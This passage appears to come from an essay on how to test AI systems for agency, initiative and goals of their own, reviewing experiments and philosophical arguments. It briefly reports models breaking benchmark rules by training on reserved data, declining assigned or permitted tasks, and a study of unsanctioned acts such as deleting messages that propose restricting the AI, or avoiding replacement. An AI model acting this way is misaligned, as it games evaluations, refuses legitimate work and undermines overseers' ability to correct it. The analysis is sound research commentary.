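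People may be in a similar position, though. A judge who doubts whether preventing reoffending should matter most is relying on another of her values, such as mercy. She can question mercy too, but only in the light of other values. A program with several aims could also test each aim against the rest and drop the one that conflicts with them most. No aim would then be exempt, although the rule for handling conflicts would stay fixed unless something revised it too. A critic could object that this still isn't choosing, because the judge understands her reasons while the program only adjusts numbers. That may be true, but the objection is then about understanding, which none of these marks measures, rather than about assessing standards.

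## Initiative: starting without being asked

The job-recommending program can revise its own standard, but it does nothing until a client opens it. Many people doubt that machines want anything because they think machines act only on orders. Initiative means starting or setting a task that nobody assigned. In practice, people use the word for at least four different things, and a system can have one without the others.

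| Sense of initiative | What an email assistant might do | A simple device that does something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without a fresh prompt | Sorts the inbox at seven every morning | A timer |
| Adding subtasks to an assigned task | Books a room when someone asks it to arrange a meeting | A route planner that fetches a key to open a locked door |
| Noticing an unstated problem | Points out that its user has missed a deadline | A smoke alarm |
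| Setting a new end | Starts writing a history of the firm, which nobody requested | A program that picks its next goal at random from a list |

Unprompted activity is not evidence of agency by itself, since a timer acts without a new prompt and has no goal. A smoke alarm is also a weak case of initiative because it detects only the problem its makers had in mind, while an assistant that spots a missed deadline has to work out that the deadline matters.

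### Lovelace's objection and the tests it inspired

In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace published *Notes by the Translator*, about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) recast this as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. This reply is weak, because a pocket calculator would also surprise anyone who had got the sum wrong.

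Turing also offered a more useful comparison. A machine might respond to an idea from outside and then fall quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes it. Or it might resemble an atomic pile above the critical size, in which a single neutron sets off a disturbance that keeps growing. If each idea leads on average to $k$ further ideas, and $k$ is below 1, then one prompt produces

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

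ideas in all. That is 5 ideas for $k = 0.8$ and 50 for $k = 0.98$, and there is no limit once $k$ reaches 1. On this picture, initiative is a matter of how far a system carries what it receives. But a program that counts upwards for ever never falls quiet either, so the content of what a system adds must matter too.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to make "originate" precise. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates their conditions. An agent passes if and only if:

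1. It produces some output.
2. The output results from a process that the agent can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

Bringsjord and his co-authors thought Turing's argument that computers can surprise us was superficial. According to an encyclopedia entry that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, they accepted that computers do things nobody intended, for instance because a programmer was careless, but denied that this means a computer originates anything.

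Riedl reports the criticism that no system can pass the test, because anyone able to build the agent could, with enough time, also explain its output. For a system that learns, the designer could work out which data it needed. The result depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. If "it learned this from its training data" is enough, no language model can pass, but if the designer has to trace every step through the network, a large model could pass by adding two numbers. A system could also go from passing to failing without any change in its behaviour, because its designers had come to understand it better.

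Riedl's own version drops the third condition. A human evaluator asks for a type of work, such as a story, that meets certain constraints. In his example, a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee vetoes requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each evaluator adds constraints until the agent fails, and the agent's score is the average number of constraints at that point. This version is much easier to run, and current language models write such stories readily. But because the evaluator supplies the task, the test measures creativity on request rather than initiative.

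Computer scientists had meanwhile adopted a weaker notion of initiative. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed "pro-activeness" among the basic properties of a software agent, along with autonomy, social ability and reactivity. A pro-active agent takes the initiative in pursuing its goals instead of only responding to events. Its user may supply all of those goals, so an agent can be pro-active without setting any of its own.

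### Choosing the steps towards a set goal

Scientific research leaves room for adding subtasks, because a researcher with a fixed problem still has to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models make those decisions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test described each experiment in words. A separate AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results, so the tested model could not make up for poor choices with good programming.

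Each run allowed 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each problem under the same conditions, and kept the best attempt. They then compared how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score $s$:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)},$$

where $s$ is the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, then $M = 2$. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost.

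So at least one model chooses experiments better than strong human researchers do on problems like these. But it was instructed to propose experiments. An ordinary optimisation program also chooses its own experiments, by trying some settings and using the results to pick the next ones. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, but their benchmark does not test that.

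The study also shows that systems sometimes add unwanted steps. Some runs included submissions that broke the rules, most often because the system had trained on data reserved for checking its work. No official submission from the newest leading models broke the rules. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems.

### Finding a problem that nobody mentioned

In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice problems in a user's files. They generated 1,000 artificial cases, each with about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents belonging to an invented office worker. A few of the documents together revealed one important problem. The model also received about 25 possible actions, only one of which would solve the problem. If a subordinate had failed to send a document, for example, the right action might be to remind them, and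 a tempting wrong one to complain to management.

The model had to name the relevant documents, describe the problem, and choose an action and give its details. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with an average mark of 0.40 out of 1 for the action. GPT-4.1-mini described the problem about as well as they did but scored only 0.20 for the action. Three people scored 0.71 for the problem and 0.67 for the action on a much easier version, with the irrelevant documents removed and the rest summarised. Their scores show that the cases make sense to people, but not that people would beat the models on the full task.

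These models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Newer models would face the same limitation in the test's design, because the required answer includes a description of the problem, so a model knows from the start that there is one and that it has to look for it. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model would raise a problem unasked, as the assistant does when it mentions a missed deadline while sorting the inbox.

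To test for noticing, an experimenter could assign an unrelated job, such as summarising tomorrow's meetings, and hide a problem in only half of the inboxes. The relevant measure is then

$$D = P(\text{raises it} \mid \text{problem}) - P(\text{raises one} \mid \text{no problem}).$$

If an assistant raises a problem in 70% of the inboxes that contain one and in 60% of those that don't, $D$ is only 0.1. The 70% rate alone would make it look attentive, but it raises problems largely regardless of whether there is one.

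### Choosing a goal from a menu

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with 175 people who had played the same game, in which players decide what to learn. The game has six potions, each made from a secret sequence of two or four ingredients. On each of 144 turns, the player picks a potion, tries a sequence and learns whether it worked. A surprise test on all the potions follows. People received no extra pay for learning the recipes, so any effort to master them was largely their own idea. Each model played a text version 50 times.

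People gradually explored the potions and then tended to rehearse the recipes in cycles. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B mostly kept using a recipe they had already found. They brewed more successfully than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they had learned fewer recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, brewed less successfully than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its potions more as people did, and had near-perfect test scores. To measure how widely players spread their choices, the researchers used entropy,

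$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of turns spent on potion $i$. Always picking the same potion gives 0, and picking all six equally often gives $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. People averaged 1.67, and most models, including Gemini, scored lower. Several models also favoured whichever potion came first on the list, which suggests that they were partly picking and not choosing. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act like a human participant, changed little.

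This is the best controlled of the experiments on goals, because it has a human comparison and varies the order of the options. But it does not show that the repetitive models had little interest in choosing goals. A model might have inferred that the point of the game was to brew as many potions as possible, and repeating a known recipe is an excellent way to do that. It would then have chosen each potion only as a means to the goal it had inferred. People may have thought the point was to learn, or may have become bored. An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by telling some players the point of the game and leaving it open for others.

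Choosing from six potions is also far from thinking of a project. Two studies of how well models choose or judge research ideas come closer. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

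Both results suggest that judging which goals are worthwhile is harder for these models than finding good ways to reach them. But the results concern the quality of the questions, and a person who chooses poor projects may still start many without being asked.

### Agents with nothing to do

The most direct way to look for new goals is to give a system no task and watch what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in total. At the end of every cycle, the software restarted the model with its full history and a note the model had written to itself. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but could not run code or reach the internet.

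Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

- **Projects (seven runs).** The agent set itself a task and worked on it methodically. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies and invented an algorithm in which "negative pheromones" repel simulated ants from bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea, checked it by imagining how it would run, and found four bugs.
- **Experiments on itself (four runs).** Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its own notes instead, and concluded that it should predict broader categories of action.
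- **Philosophy about its own nature (seven runs).** Claude Opus 4.1 went from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same when every plank is new, to theories of consciousness and the value of a finite life.

GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all six of their runs, and Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in all three. Szeider takes this consistency as a sign of stable tendencies, but he set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they pick words, between 0 and 0.2. At such low settings, repeated runs from the same prompt tend to be similar. The differences between models are more informative than the agreement between one model's runs, because every model received the same prompt.

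The operator also influenced some runs, although he spoke only when an agent wrote first. When Opus linked its own situation to Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof, the operator challenged the connection, and Opus turned to scientific theories. It reflected on finite life after the operator remarked that he was mortal. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue beyond its session.

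In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents, in one trial each, the details of a prepaid card with five dollars on it as a thank-you gift. The researchers told each agent in the prompt that it could do whatever it wanted with the money on the internet, and added, "But please spend it."

Seven refused, one stalled, and three gave the money to charity, although one of those three left the payment itself to the researchers. An agent with access to a researcher's stored profile gave to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and explained that this suited the researcher's work in security. Without the profile, the same agent chose Médecins Sans Frontières. Each version was tried only once, so the difference could be chance, but the explanation suggests that the first donation reflected the researcher's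 interests more than the agent's own.

Cesarano and colleagues wrote the study for SIGBOVIK, a humorous conference, and it has flaws. Claude Code ran in the folder that held the draft paper, read it, and declined the gift partly because it recognised the experiment. Another agent concluded that the card was stolen, and a third cited a rule against entering card numbers. These refusals show caution about payment details, but not whether the agents wanted anything the five dollars could buy. A gift without a security risk, such as extra computing time, would be a better test.

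### "Do what you want" is an instruction

Neither experiment removed the task completely. The spending prompt asked the agents to spend. Szeider's prompt said "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and said that it must proactively choose what to explore. The model could choose the subject, but it would have disobeyed the prompt by doing nothing.

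The activity that seemed unprompted also came from the software, which restarted the model after every cycle, whatever the model had written. Ten cycles of work therefore do not show that the model would have kept going without the restarts.

An empty prompt would help, but language models normally produce some text whenever the software runs them. The test therefore has to give them a way to do nothing, such as an "idle" command that carries no penalty and ends the session. The table lists this control and four others.

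| Control | What the experimenter does | Result that would suggest initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | Gives no instructions except how to use the tools, one of which is "idle" | The agent starts something although it could stop |
| Varied wording | Says "do what you want" in some runs and "nothing is needed" in others | Similar projects appear under both wordings |
| A cost for acting | Makes each action use up part of a budget that a later assignment needs | The agent gives up some of the budget for its project, and less as the cost rises |
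| Interruption | Stops the project halfway, assigns unrelated work, then leaves the agent free again | The agent returns to the project without a reminder |
| Another system's notes | Replaces the agent's notes with those of a different model | The agent returns to its own kind of project |

Each control has a weakness on its own. A timer would pass the first two, but it would act regardless of the price, so the third control checks whether the agent spends less as the price rises. An agent might also return to a project only because its notes say "next, fix the bugs", and swapping the notes tests for that.

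Szeider's study contains a hint that swapping notes between models would matter. After the ten cycles, he asked each model to rate its own level of experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human), sometimes after giving it another model's history. o3 rated itself 1 when given its own histories and averaged 5.3 when given Claude Sonnet 4's. Grok 4 went from 1 to 9.3. If a model's account of itself depends so heavily on the text it inherits, its choice of project might too. This doesn't settle the matter, because the models were rating experience, not deciding what to do.

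A project that survived all five controls would show that something in the system, besides the experimenter's wording and the restarting software, was keeping the project going. The project would not have to be wise or original, as people's spontaneous projects often aren't.

### An average that hides initiative

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader measure, the Functional Intentionality Test. They want to help regulators and companies decide how closely people should supervise a system, and they do not claim that it detects consciousness. An evaluator scores the system's behaviour from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions: purpose ($P$), foresight ($F$), volition ($V$), temporal commitment ($T$) and coherence ($C$). Temporal commitment means keeping to a plan over time, including after interruptions. The overall score is the average,

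$$\text{FIT} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}.$$

A score below 1 puts the system at level 0. Level 1 starts at 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6.

The volition scale comes closest to measuring initiative. A system scores 0 if it depends entirely on prompts, 1 if it fills small gaps, 2 if it starts simple subplans or asks for clarification, 3 if it starts multi-step plans by itself, and 4 if it sustains self-directed activity across different contexts. So most of the scale measures how large a subtask the system will add to an assigned task. A system that adds elaborate subtasks could score 3 without setting any goal of its own.

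Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate the test with an imaginary contract-drafting assistant. It proposes clauses, revises them without direct instruction, foresees legal and financial risks, and suggests negotiating positions. They give it a score of about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and recommend that a lawyer approve the important clauses. They do not list its five individual scores, so the table uses an assumed 3 for each and compares the assistant with two other invented systems.

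| System | $P$ | $F$ | $V$ | $T$ | $C$ | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract assistant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Perfect order-taker | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Rash self-starter | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

The order-taker never acts without a prompt, yet it scores higher than the contract assistant. The self-starter launches long projects and barely considers their consequences, so it needs quite different safeguards from the order-taker. The average puts all three at the same level. The bands are also sensitive to small changes. If the contract assistant lost one point on any dimension, its average would be 2.8 and it would drop to level 2.

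Chiappetta and Mahari recognise that the separate scores matter. They suggest, for example, limiting long-running plans in a system with high volition and commitment but little foresight. It would make sense to go further and base supervision directly on the five scores, using the average as a rough summary at most. They describe the test as a proposal, not a validated benchmark. Nobody has yet shown that different evaluators would give the same system similar scores, or that the levels predict harm.

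### Whose goals they are

Even if an agent passed every control and kept returning to a project nobody had suggested, a sceptic could say that its interest in such projects came from training and that the goal therefore belongs to its developers.

If goals that came from outside didn't count as a person's own, people would have few goals of their own. Evolution gave them hunger and curiosity, and upbringing gave many of them their religion or their love of music. In 1950, Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He likened the machine's initial structure to heredity and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

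Developers usually intend the goals they instil, whereas evolution has no intentions, but this difference doesn't show that the goals aren't the system's own. Parents also intend to make their children honest, and an honest adult's honesty is still her own. Philosophers disagree about what makes it hers. Harry Frankfurt argues, roughly, that people own the desires they endorse on reflection, wherever those desires came from. Alfred Mele replies that history matters too. In his best-known example, a university secretly brainwashes an easy-going philosopher so that she has the values of her most hard-working colleague. She now endorses hard work as fully as the colleague does, but her values seem less her own.

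Training a new model resembles upbringing in one respect: the model, like a young child, has no earlier values to override. Retraining a finished model to pursue different goals looks closer to brainwashing. On Mele's view, then, two models that behave identically could differ in whether their goals are their own, and no test of present behaviour would reveal the difference.

A behavioural test can answer the narrower question of what someone would have to change to change the goal. If changing a sentence in the prompt is enough, the goal comes from whoever writes the prompt. If the goal persists through every reasonable rewording and disappears only after retraining, it belongs to the trained system, much as a settled character belongs to a person. The developers would still bear some responsibility for it, as parents do for what they teach.

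Persistence, however, shows less about a model than about a person. Someone who learned the piano because her parents insisted, and who still plays twenty years after leaving home, has made the goal her own in an ordinary sense. She has had many chances to lose interest, and she has kept playing when she could have spent the time on other things. A model whose weights are frozen after training cannot lose interest in the same way. Testing what it will give up for a goal would show more than testing whether it keeps the goal.

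A program that invents goals makes a good hard case. Molinaro and colleagues describe earlier work on "autotelic" agents, which propose their own goals and get an internal reward for making progress on them. A simple version could score each goal $g$ by how much its success rate has risen lately:

$$L(g) = \text{recent success rate} - \text{earlier success rate}.$$

Suppose a robot scores each task by how much its success rate has changed, and practises the one with the highest score. Its success at stacking blocks has risen from 20% to 50%, while it always succeeds at pressing a button and always fails to catch a ball. Stacking scores 0.3 and the others score 0, so it practises stacking. Once it can stack reliably, the score falls to zero and it moves on. If it also makes up new goals by combining objects and actions it has encountered, it may pursue something its programmer didn't think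 of, such as balancing a cup on the blocks.

No one assigned the cup, so the robot has set itself a new goal in a fairly strong sense, and it did so by searching over goals. The programmer made it seek progress, but that does not rule out initiative. Evolution made children curious, and a child who balances a cup on some blocks still does it on her own initiative. A better reason to hesitate over the robot is that it has only its progress score, while the child has other motives that can override her curiosity. She may stop because she is hungry, because her brother is crying, or because she has remembered that the cup belongs to her grandmother.

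## Same behaviour, different causes

A film of the robot and the child balancing their cups might look much the same, although only the child had other motives that could have stopped her. Sceptics can turn cases like this into a general argument against behavioural tests:

1. Different processes can produce the same finite record of behaviour.
2. Whether a system is an agent depends on the process behind its behaviour.
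3. So no finite record can settle whether a system is an agent.

Behavioural scientists call it "equifinality" when different processes lead to the same result. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of two negotiators who win the same discount for their clients, one by finding out what the other side values and the second by making threats. A transcript would reveal the difference, so this example shows only that a final score leaves out too much.

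A full transcript can also mislead. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The record of either game shows brilliant chess, although the man only copies moves. Comparing the two games or removing one of his opponents would reveal this.

Different processes can produce the same behavioural record, so a record that suggests agency could have another cause. That doesn't make another cause probable, and an experimenter who suspects a particular one can design the next test to check for it. The possibility becomes a serious objection to behavioural tests if some process other than agency would pass every further test too.

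### A machine with every answer ready

Block's paper describes a rival of this kind for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In his thought experiment, a huge team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's replies are sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and again prints the next line. A version that needs less storage keeps one reply for each remark the judge could make at each point.

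Block concludes that such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. A similar table could list what a good negotiator would say at every point in a negotiation. If the programmers had listed the relevant situations, the machine would keep pursuing the discount by whatever route the other side left open, and stop if the discount became worthless, without ever comparing two options.

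The economical version needs a reply for every sequence of remarks. If the judge has $k$ possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts $n$ turns, the number of replies is

$$N = k + k^2 + \dots + k^n = \frac{k\,(k^n - 1)}{k - 1}.$$

With only 20 possible remarks and 100 bytes for each reply, the table grows like this:

| Turns | Replies stored | Space needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,368,420 | 337 megabytes, which fits on a phone |
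| 10 | About 11 trillion | About a thousand one-terabyte disks |
| 20 | About $10^{26}$ | About 11 quadrillion such disks |

Real judges have far more than 20 things to say. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) limited the judge to 500 characters a turn, mostly common words, and counted about $3 \times 10^{367}$ possible remarks. The observable universe contains only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ of the smallest volumes that physicists find meaningful, so it could not hold a table of replies to even the first turn. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how much information space and time can hold and carry. In his summary of that work, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he reports that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test lasting no more than a few seconds.

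Block had anticipated this reply. He was attacking the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, and a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. He also suggested that programmers might find tricks to shrink the table. McDermott answers that nobody has proposed a realistic way to shrink it much without serious research on language and knowledge, and that a program based on such research would no longer be trivial.

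For a practical test, it seems to be enough that the table is physically impossible to build. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the table "works", but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. A tester who knows that a machine fits inside a building, and who picks questions unpredictably from a large enough range, can therefore rule out a complete table. Block argued that people who add a condition about exponential growth to their definition of intelligence have conceded his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. This is a fair point about definitions, but a tester can accept it without giving up the practical test.

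However, a test with five turns and 20 possible remarks rules out very little, because the whole table fits on a phone. Even when a test does rule out the table, it leaves every process that is physically possible. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is far smaller than a table of positions, yet it plays fast games at grandmaster level without explicit search. Four fixed rules were enough to make Akam and colleagues' simulated habit look like planning.

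### Whether the process matters

Most people who hear of Block's machine agree that it isn't intelligent, and this is the main support for the claim that the process matters. Block himself claims only that some kinds of process are disqualifying. He thinks many other kinds can produce intelligent behaviour, and that it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians who behave like people are intelligent because their minds work quite differently. If he is right, a tester doesn't have to identify the process behind a system's behaviour, only to exclude the disqualifying ones.

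Some philosophers reject even this. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines a computer that replaces a person's brain and runs an enormous Excel workbook. Each row pairs a state of the sense organs with a bodily movement and gives the number of the spreadsheet to open next. Pelczar holds that if the computer's outputs depend on its inputs exactly as the brain's did, it has the same beliefs and other cognitive properties as the person.

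McDermott is more cautious. He imagines a program that models a human mind. Another program could convert it into a table by working out all its replies in advance, much as programmers speed up ordinary software. He argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

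Whether the process behind a behaviour matters to agency depends on which notion of agency a test is for. If being an agent means being best predicted as one, only behaviour counts. A lookup table that plays winning chess is then as much an agent as an engine that searches, and the sceptic's argument fails. If the question is whether a system searches, the process matters by definition. It is less clear whether the process matters to acting for an outcome, because Heyes and Dickinson's criteria treat an animal's behaviour as evidence of a belief and a desire, and the table was built to produce the same evidence.

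### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that knowing what a system would do in every situation is not enough to identify its goal. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For example, a man who always loses at chess might want to win but play badly, or he might want to lose and be good at choosing losing moves.

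The same behaviour can have different causes even in a cleaning robot that faces only two situations. The robot returns to its dock when its battery is low and cleans when the battery is charged. The table gives three explanations that each fit this behaviour perfectly.

| Explanation | Rewards when the battery is low | Rewards when it is charged | How the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | Dock 1, clean 0 | Dock 0, clean 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
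| Perfect minimiser of the opposite goal | Dock −1, clean 0 | Dock 0, clean −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| No preferences | Dock 0, clean 0 | Dock 0, clean 0 | Docks when low and cleans when charged, whatever the rewards |

Watching the robot in more situations would not help, because someone could add a row of suitable rewards for whatever it did next.

Both explanations predict the same behaviour from the robot, and an engineer would probably say that minimising a cost and maximising a saving are the same goal. But the choice between them matters to somebody who wants to act on the robot's behalf. A helper who accepted the maximiser's rewards would bring the dock closer, while one who accepted the minimiser's would take it away. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without further assumptions, an AI system that tries to work out what people want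 from what they do cannot rule out doing at least half as badly as possible.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest program that writes an explanation out. If $p_\pi$ is the planner that follows the policy whatever the rewards, then for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits the policy,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

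where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. The reason is that a program can apply $p$ to $R$ to get the policy, and then needs only a few more lines to say "do this regardless". So no explanation is much simpler than the one without preferences. Reversing the sign of both the rewards and the planner hardly changes the length either, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

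They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a sensible account of a person is considerably longer than these odd ones because it has to describe the person's biases. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The result is a weaker objection to tests of whether a system has any goal at all. The shortest description of a strong chess player's policy is probably a planner that aims to win. An explanation "without preferences" would then contain that planner and its aim, but describe them as a fixed rule.

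Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. They infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone, and suggest building some of these into machines. Orseau and colleagues made such an assumption by counting a system as an agent only if it does what best serves its goals, apart from occasional mistakes. Their results were useful, but this assumption excluded the perfect minimiser from the start.

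### What an agent will do somewhere new

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an AI system's behaviour outside its training environment, if the observer knows the system's goal and has seen how it behaves in training. They assume more than a sceptic would grant: that the system has a model of the world, that the model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the training environment, and that the system always picks the action the model rates best.

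Suppose that a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to make as many patients as possible healthy. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Of these, half recover with A and all recover with B. A hospital then starts giving every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. For the other 60% of patients, nobody has seen how either treatment works when their blood pressure is good. The AI might believe either of two models that fit all the training data:

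| | Recover with A | Recover with B | What the AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, under model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, under model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, the smallest advantage that B could have over A in the AI's view is

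$$P_B(\text{good, healthy}) + P_A(\text{good, ill}) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4,$$

where $P_B(\text{good, healthy})$ is the share of patients on B who had good blood pressure and recovered, and $P_A(\text{good, ill})$ is the share on A who had good blood pressure and stayed ill. Because the result is below zero, the AI might choose A. But suppose that 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, and that the two shares were 0.8 and 0.5. The result would be 0.3, and an observer could be certain that the AI would not choose A. Predictions therefore improve when the new situation resembles one that was common in training.

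Other results show that past behaviour rules out nothing if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what. If the AI has also learned to predict correctly in several different environments, the range of possible behaviour narrows. If it is secretly pursuing something merely correlated with patients' health, the range widens, and it includes every possible behaviour if the observer doesn't know how strong the correlation is. Past behaviour also cannot show whether the AI believes that a patient from another social group would have fared equally well under the same decision.

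These limits concern what an observer can be certain of. They allow for every model that fits the data, however strange, though training may make some models much more likely than others. Still, they show that even if an observer assumes a system is an agent and knows its goal, they also need to know what it believes to predict its behaviour in new situations.

### Training text that describes agents

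A language model that acts like an agent in a test may be continuing a familiar kind of story, an explanation that does not arise for rats. Its training text describes people who want things, weigh options and resist threats, as well as fictional machines that do the same.

Schulz and Scheuber call this problem the extrapolation explanation, and their devaluation experiment is meant to deal with it. Their main example is a study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4's anxiety score rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell partway back after it then read a relaxation text. Published writing describes how people answer such questionnaires after a trauma, so a model could produce these scores without having anything like anxiety.

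To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber propose asking other models to forecast the result:

1. Choose at least two language models from other developers, which take no part in the experiment.
2. Show them the text that the tested model will read and tell them what the experimenter will measure.
3. Ask them to predict the result for a person and for a model, with the question worded in several ways.
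4. Compare the forecasts with the results of repeated runs.

When they did this for the anxiety study, three models from other developers predicted both the direction and the size of the rise and the fall. The study therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. The models did not predict two other results. In the original study, the score also fell after a vacuum-cleaner manual, which Ben-Zion and colleagues had used as a neutral control, but it did not when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four other models. In these new runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber do not take either result as evidence of a state, but they consider the second a good place to start examining that model's internals.

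They also audited 43 studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or produced a comparable state in one. None of the studies of machines trained on text included a forecast or any other test that ruled out extrapolation. In nine studies, extrapolation could not explain the result because the machine had never trained on text or had received the same input in every condition. In another 27, extrapolation remained a possible explanation. The other seven did not try to produce a state. Three studies compared rival theories of a human condition, but none did so conclusively. Two language models from different developers classified the studies independently and agreed on 41 of them.

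The audit shows that it is still an open question whether the machines were imitating. Schulz and Scheuber's forecast is a new proposal, so earlier researchers could hardly have used it. As they point out, a correct forecast does not show that a process is absent, since a model that had the process would give the same answers. Similarly, being able to predict that a thirsty person will drink does not show that the person isn't thirsty.

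The same probe would suit many tests of agency. If a model tries to avoid being replaced, for example, experimenters could ask other models what they would expect it to do. Scenarios would be most informative when the available text suggests one action and the supposed goal requires another. If an agent deletes files, they are gone whether it was pursuing a goal or imitating a fictional character, so the distinction matters less for safety in the short run. It matters more for predicting what the agent will do when the situation no longer resembles a story.

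### Strategic and non-strategic causes

If a model misbehaves to achieve something, it should misbehave more when there is more to gain. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Propensity Inference*. They studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, which goes against norms or people's intentions, such as deleting messages that suggest restricting the AI.

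The researchers varied 12 features of the situation. Six were strategic, such as whether the model's aims conflicted with those of the people in the scenario or whether anyone was monitoring it. These features changed what a model with its own goals might gain or risk. The other six, such as the scenario's date, were non-strategic. The researchers switched the features on and off at random in 11 test environments, with 23 models and over 600,000 runs, and used a statistical model to estimate each feature's effect.

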